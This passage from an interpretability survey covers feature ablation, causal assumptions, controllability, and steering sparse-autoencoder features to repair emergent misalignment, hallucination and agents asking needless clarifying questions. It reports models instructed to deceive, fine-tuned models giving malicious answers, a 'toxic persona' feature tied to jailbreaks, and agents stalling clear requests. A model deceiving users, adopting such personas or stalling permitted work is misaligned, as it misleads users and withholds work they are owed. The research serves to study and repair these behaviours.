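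Picozzi also computed the squared first-order effect on a chosen output divided by the Fisher cost. This ratio is meant to find selective edits. Its correlation with the fraction of the total probability change that fell on the chosen token was 0.935, compared with 0.506 for the plain gradient estimate. The plain estimate was much better at predicting the raw size of the effect on that token, with a correlation of 0.987 compared with 0.525 for the ratio. Because the ratio squares the effect, it cannot distinguish a repair from further damage either. To shortlist features for a rescue test, it would be sensible to rank them by the signed gradient effect on *b* and use the Fisher cost to estimate side effects.

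### Features a probe reads and features that drive behaviour

*Decodability is Not Causality* shows the difference between features that carry information and features that affect a model's output. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They then ranked its SAE features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction aligned with a probe that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changed with the feature's strength. Only 12 features appeared in both top-100 lists, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

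Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12.1% of the model's answers. The 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped 6.1%, the 16 with the steepest slopes flipped 5.4%, and 16 random ones flipped 0.8%. Ablating the best-aligned features flipped about half as many answers as ablating the features on both lists, even though it removed more of the activation's length (13.9% against 5.7%) and shifted the probe's reading more than three times as far.

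The steep-slope ranking used only the average size of the slope, whereas the first-order effect of an ablation is the slope multiplied by the feature's strength. If a feature has a steep slope but almost no strength, ablating it removes almost nothing. The ranking's poor result therefore need not contradict the success of gradients in the other experiments. A set chosen by combining alignment with strength did best, flipping 17.6% of answers, which fits this explanation.

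Ablating features can change a model's answers without rescuing normal behavior. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the 16 features from both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy was already low because the model had been instructed to deceive, and it fell further, from 40.3% to 33.0%. If truthful answers count as normal, these features have a clear causal effect but a negative rescue score.

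### How the replacement value changes the answer

If an experimenter sets a feature to a fixed value *r* instead of zero, the first-order effect becomes

$$-(E[f] - r)\,E[s] - \operatorname{cov}(f, s)$$

The covariance term stays the same. When *r* is the feature's average over the same runs, the mean-activation term is zero, leaving only the covariance term. In the four-run example, zero-ablation raises the output by an average of 1 and mean-ablation by an average of 1.5.

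*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws the same distinction for attention heads. A head that produces the same useful output on every prompt would look important under zero-ablation but useless under mean-ablation.

The two methods can disagree about which component matters most. In Gemma-2-2B, an experimenter looked for the attention head behind an SAE feature that fires when a word or phrase is repeated. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's strength by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head the experimenter reported, which suggested a simple circuit of one head and one feature. Mean-ablation did not show that circuit. Replacing head 3's output with its mean raised the feature's strength by 7%, and the largest change was a 14% rise from mean-ablating head 2, which had barely any effect when zeroed.

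We can't tell from these two numbers whether the 57% drop from zeroing head 3 was a false result. An attention head almost never outputs exactly zero in ordinary use, so zeroing one puts the network in an off-distribution state, and the drop could be a reaction to that. But the experimenter took the mean over the same kind of repeated-word prompts used in the test, so mean-ablation may have preserved the signal that head 3 supplies on such prompts.

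*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids this second problem in its mean-ablations by averaging over altered versions of the task's prompts. It also points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network component. This objection is weaker for SAE features, most of which are zero on most inputs. But setting a feature to zero while all the features that usually occur with it stay active may create a combination that never otherwise occurs in the network.

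The choice of replacement output doesn't always change which component ranks first. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall, and the MLP block in the first layer ranks first whether the experimenters replace its output with zero, the mean or the output from another prompt. The sizes of the effects still depend on the method.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a principled way to choose the replacement value. They distinguish deletion, which is the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, which is the harm done by the replacement itself. The replacement may carry false information about the input or conflict with the rest of the network. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest, on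 average, to the original model's.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. A random replacement drawn independently of the input has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses from the constants it might produce, which cannot be lower than the lowest of those losses. Li and Janson tested the method on sentences of the John-and-Mary type in GPT-2. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the damage of zero-ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean-ablation. So most of the "importance" that the usual methods measured there came from the replacement value.

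Optimal ablation doesn't carry over directly to a rescue test. In an abnormal run, the original model's predictions are faulty, so the method would select the constant that best preserves the fault. One could instead select the constant that best restores normal behaviour, but that is steering, which measures what a feature could do at its best setting rather than what its current activity does.

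### What a causal claim has to assume

Even a large effect from a well-chosen ablation supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state these assumptions openly, as economists do when they make causal claims. They searched the main texts of ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. An audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders were very unlikely to find such a section because they read only abstracts and details such as venue and year.

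Lin and Liu list the assumptions separately for probing with ablation, for SAEs and for activation patching. A rescue test on an SAE feature involves all three lists:

- The relevant information sits in a few units and is not spread over many.
- The ablation removes all of the target concept and leaves none of it in the SAE error term.
- The SAE has found the features that the network itself uses, and not one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite a finding that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one.
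- Each feature stands for one concept and does not break down into simpler features.
- The dictionary contains all the features that matter to the behaviour.
- The edit does not switch on a parallel route that was dormant before.
- The chosen measure reflects the behaviour that the claim is about.

When we interpret an ablation score, we also assume that the code removes what the experimenter thinks it removes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that was supposed to zero one attention head in GPT-2 but made the edit after the network had already mixed the outputs of all the heads. Its scores had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a correct ablation, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

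With the error fixed, Huang's top five heads for a word-copying task passed most of the usual checks. The ranking was stable across two halves of the data, and on held-out prompts the heads had a much larger effect than random heads or other heads from the same layers. But Huang couldn't show that the heads were specific to copying. The evidence that they affected copying more than arithmetic was only suggestive at first (*p* = 0.078) and weaker in a larger run (*p* = 0.274).

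Some claims depend on more of these assumptions than others. The claim that ablating a feature restores normal behaviour on new prompts can be true even if the feature mixes two concepts, or if another SAE would have split it into three. Supporting that claim requires a sound measure, correct code and fresh data. Supporting the claim that the feature represents the cause of the fault requires a good deal more, including a dictionary that matches how the network works.

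## Experiments that restore normal behaviour in language models

Much of the work on repairing language models by editing features concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on harmful examples from one narrow field starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes. Emergent misalignment suits rescue experiments because the original model, or a copy fine-tuned on good examples, shows normal behaviour on the same prompts. But most of these experiments steer features instead of ablating them, which affects which features look like good intervention targets.

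### Subtracting a misaligned persona

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while copies fine-tuned on the correct ones did not. A grader model scored each response for malice from 1 to 5, and responses scoring 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

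To narrow a thousand candidate features to ten, the researchers first added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations, at 0.4 times the length of a typical activation at that layer. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and retested each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, choosing the highest strength that kept incoherent answers within a 10% limit. Subtracting the final ten directions from the misaligned models' activations, under the same limit, reduced misalignment.

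The strongest of the ten features was feature 10, labelled the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a role. Adding it to normal GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues tested one explanation for why training on bad advice about cars would activate a villain persona. They added feature 10 to the original model and measured how well the model then predicted the training data. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning can therefore easily fit the bad examples by increasing this one feature, which also brings out the rest of the persona.

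These results don't give feature 10 a rescue score, because Wang and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount at every token, which can push the activation well past the point where the feature is off. Their experiment shows that the direction can reduce misalignment, but not how much of the misalignment depended on the feature's own activity. For ablation, they cite Soligo and colleagues, who took the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers and removed that direction from several misaligned models, which became more aligned. Zeroing ten misalignment-related SAE features together also lowered the misalignment rate in two smaller open models, though not to zero, but neither of these ablation results ranks single features.

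The repair score also depends on which behaviour *b* measures. Adding feature 10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate, while adding feature 31, one of the sarcasm features, caused factual errors. If *b* counts only malicious answers, a repair could score close to 1 even if the model still gives false information. The 10% limit on incoherence would not exclude such a repair either.

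Wang and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning to repair a GPT-4o that had become misaligned through insecure code. After 35 steps on secure code (about 120 examples, by their count), its misalignment score was 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead brought the score to 0.5%. In the model trained on health advice, feature 10 became less active but stayed above its original level, which suggests that a repair can bring behaviour almost back to normal without fully restoring the feature.

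### Protective features

*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 OpenAI blog post by Tom Dupré la Tour, examines the thousand features whose activity fell most, which Wang and colleagues left off their shortlist. Dupré la Tour added each feature back to the misaligned models at a strength of 0.4 times the median length of the activations, and found that several re-aligned the models.

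The most effective re-aligning feature was feature −1, whose activity had fallen furthest. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. The other re-aligning features also reduced misalignment but increased incoherence. Feature −1 is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in web text it is active on explanatory and instructional writing. Many of the other strong re-aligning features relate to giving advice or answering questions. Dupré la Tour concludes that fine-tuning on bad advice suppresses the model's usual helpful persona as well as activating a harmful one.

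Adding a misaligned-persona feature to normal GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting such a feature from a misaligned model helped to repair it. However, subtracting many of the best re-aligning features from normal GPT-4o produced little misalignment. OpenAI describes the misaligned personas as active drivers of misalignment and the re-aligning features as protective.

A small change to the earlier worked example shows how such an asymmetry can arise. In that example, S suppressed a behaviour that P or Q could drive, and turning S up fully repaired the abnormal run. Suppose that in a normal run S is 1 and both P and Q are 0. Removing S leaves *b* at 0, because neither P nor Q is driving the behaviour that S would suppress.

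A test that only sets features to zero would miss protective features, because they are already nearly inactive in the abnormal run. Ablating one in a normal run wouldn't reveal it either, since misalignment would hardly rise. Mean-ablation might reveal it if the average comes from normal runs, because the edit would then restore some of the missing activity. An average from the abnormal runs would leave the feature almost inactive.

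Dupré la Tour steered every feature with the same strength, regardless of how much of it fine-tuning had removed, so adding feature −1 could repair the model even if losing that feature didn't cause the fault. Dupré la Tour also measured the asymmetry only at that strength, and stronger steering might do more damage to a normal model. A model judged answers with the feature added to be clear and practical, and answers with it subtracted to be creative and whimsical. This hints that adding the feature might make the model worse at creative work, which neither the misalignment score nor the incoherence score would detect.

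### Attribution between good and bad completions

Ranking features by their change in activity requires a second model for comparison. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) select candidate features using a single model that sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt. They collect pairs of good and bad completions and estimate how much each feature favoured the bad one.

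The estimate approximates a mean-ablation. For a completion with loss *L* (the negative log-probability the model gives it), the effect of replacing the amount of direction $v_i$ in the activation *x* with its average is roughly

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot v_i)\,\big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot v_i\big)$$

where *g* is the gradient of *L* and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The score is high when two things hold at once: more of the direction would make the completion likelier, and the activation already contains more of it than usual. They average this over the tokens of the prompt, then subtract the score for the good completion from the score for the bad one. The prompt is the same for both, so the activations are too, and only the gradients differ. One backward pass per completion covers all two million features, where direct ablation would need a separate run for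 each.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing contrast attribution with ranking by the gradient alone. The gradient identifies features that could produce the bad completion if someone turned them up, whereas attribution identifies those that were active and contributed to it. This distinction is close to the one between controllability and rescue.

The researchers tried the method on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs, and on a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a simulated user's beliefs, using 148 pairs. For each model, they took the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by change in activity, steered with all of them, and had GPT-5 grade the results. The attribution list contained more features that could move the model away from the bad behaviour, or move a separate, well-behaved model towards it, and its features had a larger average effect.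 The researchers also marked the typical range of effects from random features for comparison.

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. Its direction promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political argument. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. Its top examples would not have suggested intervening on it to address bad medical advice. It may not be the best target, though, because a feature this general could affect a lot of harmless text as well as harmful text.

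The formula also applies to protective features. Suppose the activation contains two units less than usual of a protective direction, and each unit would raise the loss on the bad completion by 0.3. Then δ = −(0.3)(−2) = 0.6. A harmful feature that is two units above average and lowers that loss by 0.3 per unit gets the same 0.6. Attribution can therefore assign a positive score to a feature's absence, which zero-ablation can't do. But the harmful feature needs to be subtracted and the protective one added. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested their candidates in the misaligned model by subtracting them, which would make the model's behaviour worse if the feature were protective. Anyone choosing intervention targets from such a list should check whether each feature is above or below its average, or steer in both directions.

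### The replication on open-weight models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeats much of this work on four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned control copies on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two excludes feature changes that come merely from training on a field such as medicine. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35.00% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for the controls.

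They looked at the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, read their descriptions, and chose about 30 per model that seemed relevant. When they added these features to the aligned models, 25 of the 126 induced misalignment. The strongest, a jailbreak-persona feature in Gemma 3, made 62.08% of answers misaligned, compared with 35.00% after fine-tuning.

As a control, they steered with 50 random features from the same top-200 lists in three of the models. This produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the chosen features. The comparison is demanding because the random features had also changed a lot during fine-tuning. Reading the descriptions evidently helped, but how much a feature's activity had risen did not correlate with the effect of steering.

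The repair experiments subtracted harmful features and added protective ones. Subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced Gemma 2's misalignment to about 1% in all three fields. Adding features that fine-tuning had suppressed worked about as well, as the table shows for the medical models. The last column gives the result of applying the rescue formula to steering, with the control copy as the normal model.

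| Model | Feature added | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Assistant role claims | 22.92% | 1.67% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety and consent warnings | 20.74% | 2.50% | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% | 0.95 |

An experimenter who only zeroed features would probably have ranked all three near the bottom. So protective features are not unique to GPT-4o or to OpenAI's SAE.

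The numbers in the table probably overstate the effect a little, since they are among the best results from many combinations of feature and strength. The random-feature test covered only inducing misalignment, so it doesn't measure how often steering with a random feature would re-align a model. Neither kind of repair reduced incoherence, and the models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair than those trained on bad medical advice.

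Subtracting the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently re-align those models. This matters especially for ranking, because a feature can strongly misalign a normal model without being the cause of misalignment in a fine-tuned one. The researchers suggest that repair works best when the feature induces misalignment in the same way as the fine-tuning did.

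All these studies find their features by examining a model that already misbehaves, so a feature could be a by-product of misalignment that happens to steer well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then testing their role in misalignment against random sets of the same number of directions. This gives better evidence of causation than finding the features afterwards, but it still doesn't tell us which single feature to edit.

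### An edit that beat random and made hallucination worse

Misalignment graders look for conspicuous behaviour. Hallucination, where a model states false things as fact, is less obvious, so an edit that makes it worse can easily look like a repair.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) describes SAE features that indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. Such features are attractive intervention targets because adjusting them might make the model answer when it has the information and decline when it doesn't. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason. The best SAE feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known entity gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is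 guessing.) A linear probe scored 0.887, which was not significantly better. Steering with the SAE feature did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse.

Vicentino then ablated the top 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations away from that of ablating random sets of the same size. By the usual standards this looks like a success. But when Claude, acting as a judge, checked whether the answers were correct, the results for known entities were these:

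| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect answers | 62% | 77% |
| Everything else | 30% | 23% |

The last row is 100% minus the other two, and presumably consists mostly of refusals. If *b* were the share of known entities that the model declines to discuss, the edit would appear to help, since fewer questions went unanswered. But the rescue score would be negative if *b* were the share of wrong answers, because the additional answers were made up.

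The random sets were a sound control for testing whether these 200 features matter, but they could not show whether the features matter in a useful way, because an edit that reliably causes hallucination would also have a larger effect than a random one. The model also answered only 8% of questions correctly about entities it supposedly knew, so there was little normal behaviour to restore. The test questions are worth checking before drawing wider conclusions about such features.

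The same problem appears in a milder form on multiple-choice questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues steered error-predicting features at three strengths and checked whether the answer margin moved further with each increase. It did so in only 51.8% of 8,256 feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for random active features.

Editing many features at once can work when the experimenter measures both the target behaviour and the side effects. *AudioSAE* (2026) studied Whisper, a speech recogniser that sometimes transcribes words from recordings containing no speech. Steering the top 100 features cut the rate of these false detections from 0.37 to 0.11 on average, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Stronger steering badly damaged the transcription of real speech. The desired behaviour on noise is simple (write nothing), and the researchers measured the damage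 to ordinary speech transcription directly. Vicentino's correctness check, which exposed the failure, is the equivalent measurement for hallucination.

### Agents that ask needless questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, take their abnormal runs from moments when a supervisor would have to correct an AI agent. In their test, the agent receives a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and must either act on one item or ask a clarifying question. Each request comes in two versions that differ only in the list. In one version exactly one item fits, so the agent doesn't need to ask, and in the other the request is ambiguous.

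A fixed rule took the place of a human supervisor and labelled the needless questions. The researchers checked its labels against those of two people (one of them the first author), who agreed with the rule very closely. Only five of thirteen model families were suitable, because a model had to ask needless questions on some clear requests and act directly on others. Four of the five asked questions on 84–90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%.

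Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the agent would ask. They then patched the activation only along the probe's direction, at one layer and at the last token of the prompt. The smaller of two doses moved the activation to its average value in runs where the agent acted. The larger overshot that average by the distance between the "ask" and "act" averages. They fixed both doses on training examples before the test.

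| Model | Needless questions removed, smaller dose | Needless questions removed, larger dose | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% | 97% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 12% | 83% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20% | 72% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16% | 95% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% | 0 of 24 |

The larger dose has an impressive effect, but the smaller one is closer to a rescue because it restores a normal value. Restoring this one coordinate fixed at most a fifth of the errors in four of the five families. The random directions are also a weak control, because the researchers tested them only with the smaller dose, which hardly moves the activation along a random direction. The zero results for random directions therefore don't rule out that any large push would stop some questions.

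Another control used a "style" direction, taken from the difference between telling the agent always to ask and telling it never to ask. At the smaller dose on gemma, this direction removed all 76 needless questions, while the probe's direction removed 9. On Qwen, the style direction removed 5 of 74 and the probe's removed 15. So the direction that best predicted the behaviour was not always the most effective one to intervene on.

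The patched answers were mostly sensible. When Qwen generated complete replies, 99% were well-formed actions and 95% chose the right item. On Gemma, all 65 replies that changed to an action chose the right one.

Zavattari and colleagues used a second probe to test whether models ask needless questions because they register the request as ambiguous. In four families, the probe's reading of ambiguity was correct even when the agent asked anyway. They patched this reading in both directions in two families, with almost no effect: making the request look clearer removed at most 1 of 74 questions on Qwen and none of 76 on gemma. Only in Phi-4 did the needless questions go with real uncertainty. For most of these models, then, trying to improve ambiguity detection would mean repairing something that already worked.

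On gemma, ten SAE features predicted the behaviour as well as the probe did, but setting them to typical "act" values removed it on only 7 of 78 questions. Features specific to the decision and unrelated to style removed it on none. The 7 of 78 is not comparable with the 83% in the table, because the SAE test used the smaller dose, at which the probe's own direction removed the behaviour on 9 of 76. The random SAE features were inactive on these prompts, so they are a weak control.

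#### A repair that runs only when needed

An edit that stopped all questions would also stop the useful ones. Zavattari and colleagues therefore combined the two probes and patched Qwen only when one indicated a clear request and the other an upcoming question. In three sets of 200 new episodes, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Legitimate questions fell by only 2 to 4 out of about 93. On ambiguous requests, the agent acted without asking slightly more often, for example 11 times instead of 8 in about 100. Those errors are fewer but may be more serious, since the agent could send the wrong document rather than just waste someone's time. Simply instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the supervisor intervene more often in all three sets.

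Making the repair permanent was less predictable, because the place where a temporary edit succeeds isn't reliably the place to retrain. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the corrections, either in all layers or only in those near where patching had worked. On Qwen, the restricted version passed every check in three runs, while training all layers removed too many legitimate questions. On gemma the result was reversed, and the restricted version never asked a question again, even about ambiguous requests. The researchers had written down two rules in advance to predict which version would work, and both failed.

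Another of their agents' failures came from the software around the model, not from the model's features. In 45–67% of episodes across three models, the agent asked a legitimate question, received an answer and then asked again. In the two models they retested, the problem disappeared once the software included the agent's previous question in the prompt. A feature edit might well have suppressed the second question and received a high rescue score without fixing the cause.

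### Depression- and mania-like features

In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) mostly try to create an unwanted behaviour, whereas the previous experiments try to remove one. Their aim is to see whether features can sustain each other. In a similar theory from psychiatry, guilt can cause low mood, low mood can cause hopelessness, and hopelessness can deepen the guilt, trapping a person in the loop. The researchers looked for similar loops in twelve language models. They state that their results do not imply that the models feel distress.

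The researchers chose six pairs of opposite symptoms, one of depression and one of mania, such as low self-esteem and grandiosity, or guilt and lack of remorse. Because an ordinary SAE may have no feature for any of these, they trained one on whole sentences with labels, so that its first twelve features had to recognise the twelve symptoms. Adding a feature to the activations made the model express the corresponding symptom and changed its decisions in simulated encounters. Increasing negativity bias, for instance, led the model to make fewer helpful choices and more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant ones.

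Lee and colleagues looked for loops by asking each model the same 30 questions about its mood and outlook in each of 50 rounds. The prompt for each question included the model's previous answers to the other 29, but not its previous answer to that question. They steered one symptom feature for the first 25 rounds. Other features on the same side also became active, and many stayed active after the steering ended.

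A model that merely continues in a gloomy tone after reading gloomy answers would show the same persistence, because only the text of the other 29 answers carries over from one round to the next, not the activations. The study's experiment on resistance is better evidence against that explanation. The researchers wrote prompts that activated either one symptom feature or several together, then added an instruction to respond in a normal, neutral way. After controlling for the strength of activation, they found that the instruction reduced activity less when several features were active. They argue that a mere preference for consistent text would have made the single symptom more resistant, since that text is more uniform. Most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did show greater resistance with a single symptom.

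The controls were the single-symptom prompts and comparisons between related and opposite features. The researchers chose steering strengths that did not make the text degenerate, and always offered the model a harmless option in the simulated encounters. But they did not ablate a symptom feature in a model that was already showing symptoms, so none of the twelve features has a rescue score. If the features do reinforce each other, ablating one might have little effect because the rest could sustain the pattern, and the behaviour might later return. A direct test would start with a model showing several symptoms, ablate each feature alone and then in groups, and measure whether the model's decisions in the simulated encounters return to normal.

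## Controllability: how far pushing a feature moves behaviour

Most of the repairs described so far used steering, so they are evidence of controllability. In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with driving a system to a chosen state, controllability depends on how much energy that takes. In interpretability, the word usually means a measured response to steering. We start with the engineering definition because it shows how controllability differs from the effect of an ablation.

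### Energy and the Gramian

Control theorists often start from a linear system, whose state changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)$$

Here the state *x*(*t*) is a list of numbers, such as the activity of each brain region at time *t*. The matrix *A* describes how the regions affect one another, *u*(*t*) is the input we choose, and the columns of *B* are the directions in which the input pushes the state. The system is controllable if, for any two states, some input can take it from one to the other in a given time *T*.

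A system can meet this condition and still be impossible to control in practice, because the input it needs may be enormous. The controllability Gramian measures the cost:

$$W(T) = \int_0^T e^{At} B B^{\top} e^{A^{\top} t}\,dt$$

The term $e^{At}B$ is the effect that a brief push still has after a time *t*. Multiplying it by its own transpose (marked ⊤) gives a square matrix of the directions the push reaches and how strongly it reaches them. The integral adds up these matrices over the whole period. If the system starts at zero, the least energy that takes it to a state $x_T$ is

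$$x_T^{\top}\, W(T)^{-1}\, x_T$$

where energy means the squared size of the input, added up over time. The states within reach of one unit of energy fill an ellipsoid, which is long in the cheap directions and short in the expensive ones.

Often we can push only in certain directions and care about only some of the results. For this case, Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, divides a fixed amount of intervention among candidate inputs $b_1, \dots, b_m$. A matrix *C* picks out the outputs of interest, and each input gets a weight $p_i$. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The Gramian for the outputs is then a weighted sum:

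$$W(p,T) = \sum_i p_i W_i(T)$$

$W_i(T)$, the Gramian for input *i* alone, is the earlier integral with $b_i$ in place of *B*, multiplied by *C* on the left and the transpose of *C* on the right.

Sato defines two scores, each of which is a set of weights. The volumetric score maximises the determinant of *W*(*p*,*T*), and therefore the volume of the ellipsoid of reachable outputs. The average-energy score minimises the trace of the inverse matrix, and therefore the average energy needed to reach a random target at distance one.

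In an invented example with two inputs and two outputs, the first input moves only the first output, with a Gramian entry of 4, and the second moves only the second output, with an entry of 1. The volumetric score gives each input a weight of one half. The average-energy score gives one third to the strong input and two thirds to the weak one, because the second output takes more energy to move and so benefits more from extra weight. A high allocation score therefore doesn't always mean a powerful input. With a single output, though, both scores put all the weight on the input with the largest $W_i$. A rescue test is closest to that case, since it measures behaviour by one number, *b*.

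The weights can also guide an experiment. Sato (2026), in *Operational Interpretation of Controllability Allocation Scores via Randomized Interventions*, treats each weight as the probability of choosing that input in a trial, for instance when stimulating different groups of neurons over many trials. The experimenter fixes these probabilities before knowing the target and sets the stimulation's strength afterwards. If the experimenter can choose how each stimulation varies over time, the minimum expected energy needed to produce a given average response follows the same formula as before, so the same weights are optimal.

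### Slopes and doses in a language model

The effect of a small enough edit to a language model is roughly proportional to the edit's size, even though the model is not linear. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, uses this approximation to choose where to steer, and defines an edit's energy as its squared length, averaged over prompts. For a feature whose direction has length one, let *s* be the slope of *b* along that direction. An edit that adds β units along it has energy β² and changes *b* by about β*s*. Changing *b* by *q* takes energy of about (*q*/*s*)², so a feature with twice the slope needs a quarter of the energy.

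Zero-ablating a feature changes the behaviour by about −*fs*, so the effect depends on the feature's strength *f* as well as its slope *s*. Ablating a feature that is off therefore has no effect, even if its slope is steep. Such a feature may still need the smallest push to change the behaviour, as with the protective features that re-aligned misaligned models.

Steering often uses pushes too large for this approximation, and researchers have no common unit for the size of a push. In its persona experiments, OpenAI scaled each push to the length of the whole activation, while other researchers scale it to the feature's own usual strength. This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that feature J has a slope of 0.01 and a peak strength of 100, and feature K has a slope of 0.3 and a peak strength of 2. Adding one unit of each changes *b* by 0.01 for J and 0.3 for K, but adding each feature's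 peak strength changes *b* by 1 for J and 0.6 for K.

### Input features and output features

Researchers commonly choose a feature for steering by looking at the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this often selects features that respond to a concept but don't make the model write about it. They call these "input features" and the ones that do affect the model's words "output features".

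To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes. They get this list from the logit lens, which applies the model's final step (turning an activation into a score for every token) to the direction itself. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on the list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up by ten times the strength of the most active feature. They then take the top-ranked token from the list and compute

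$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where *r* is the token's rank among the model's predictions, *p* is its probability and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it.

A layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no relevant effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school" as if it had just read "primary". A layer 22 feature whose direction promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, steering with it made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair.

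Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores but near-zero output scores, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Those in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both.

Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered text, from 0.5–0.6 per continuation to 1.1–1.4. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score uses the same list of tokens. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text on a scale from 0 to 2. In Gemma-2-9B, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, which are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold improvements. Arad and colleagues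 describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered features with the lower scores that AxBench had published for SAEs, 0.191 and 0.140. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07 or more at both layers.

The output score suits concepts with their own vocabulary, such as hair. Behaviours like deceiving the user or asking needless questions have no fixed vocabulary, so a feature that controls one could easily have a low output score. For these behaviours, there is no good substitute for steering in abnormal runs and measuring *b*.

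### Whether clearer features steer better

The evidence that easily understood features are good choices for steering is weak. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. They scored steering with AxBench.

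Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, meaning that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active per token (τ = 0.54), and disappeared among the least sparse.

They then selected features by how much turning them up raised or lowered the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens. This improved steering scores by 52.5% on average compared with selection by output score. Part of the gain may come from trying several subsets of the ranked features and keeping the best one for each SAE. Among the selected features, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. All these comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't directly show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE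 steer better.

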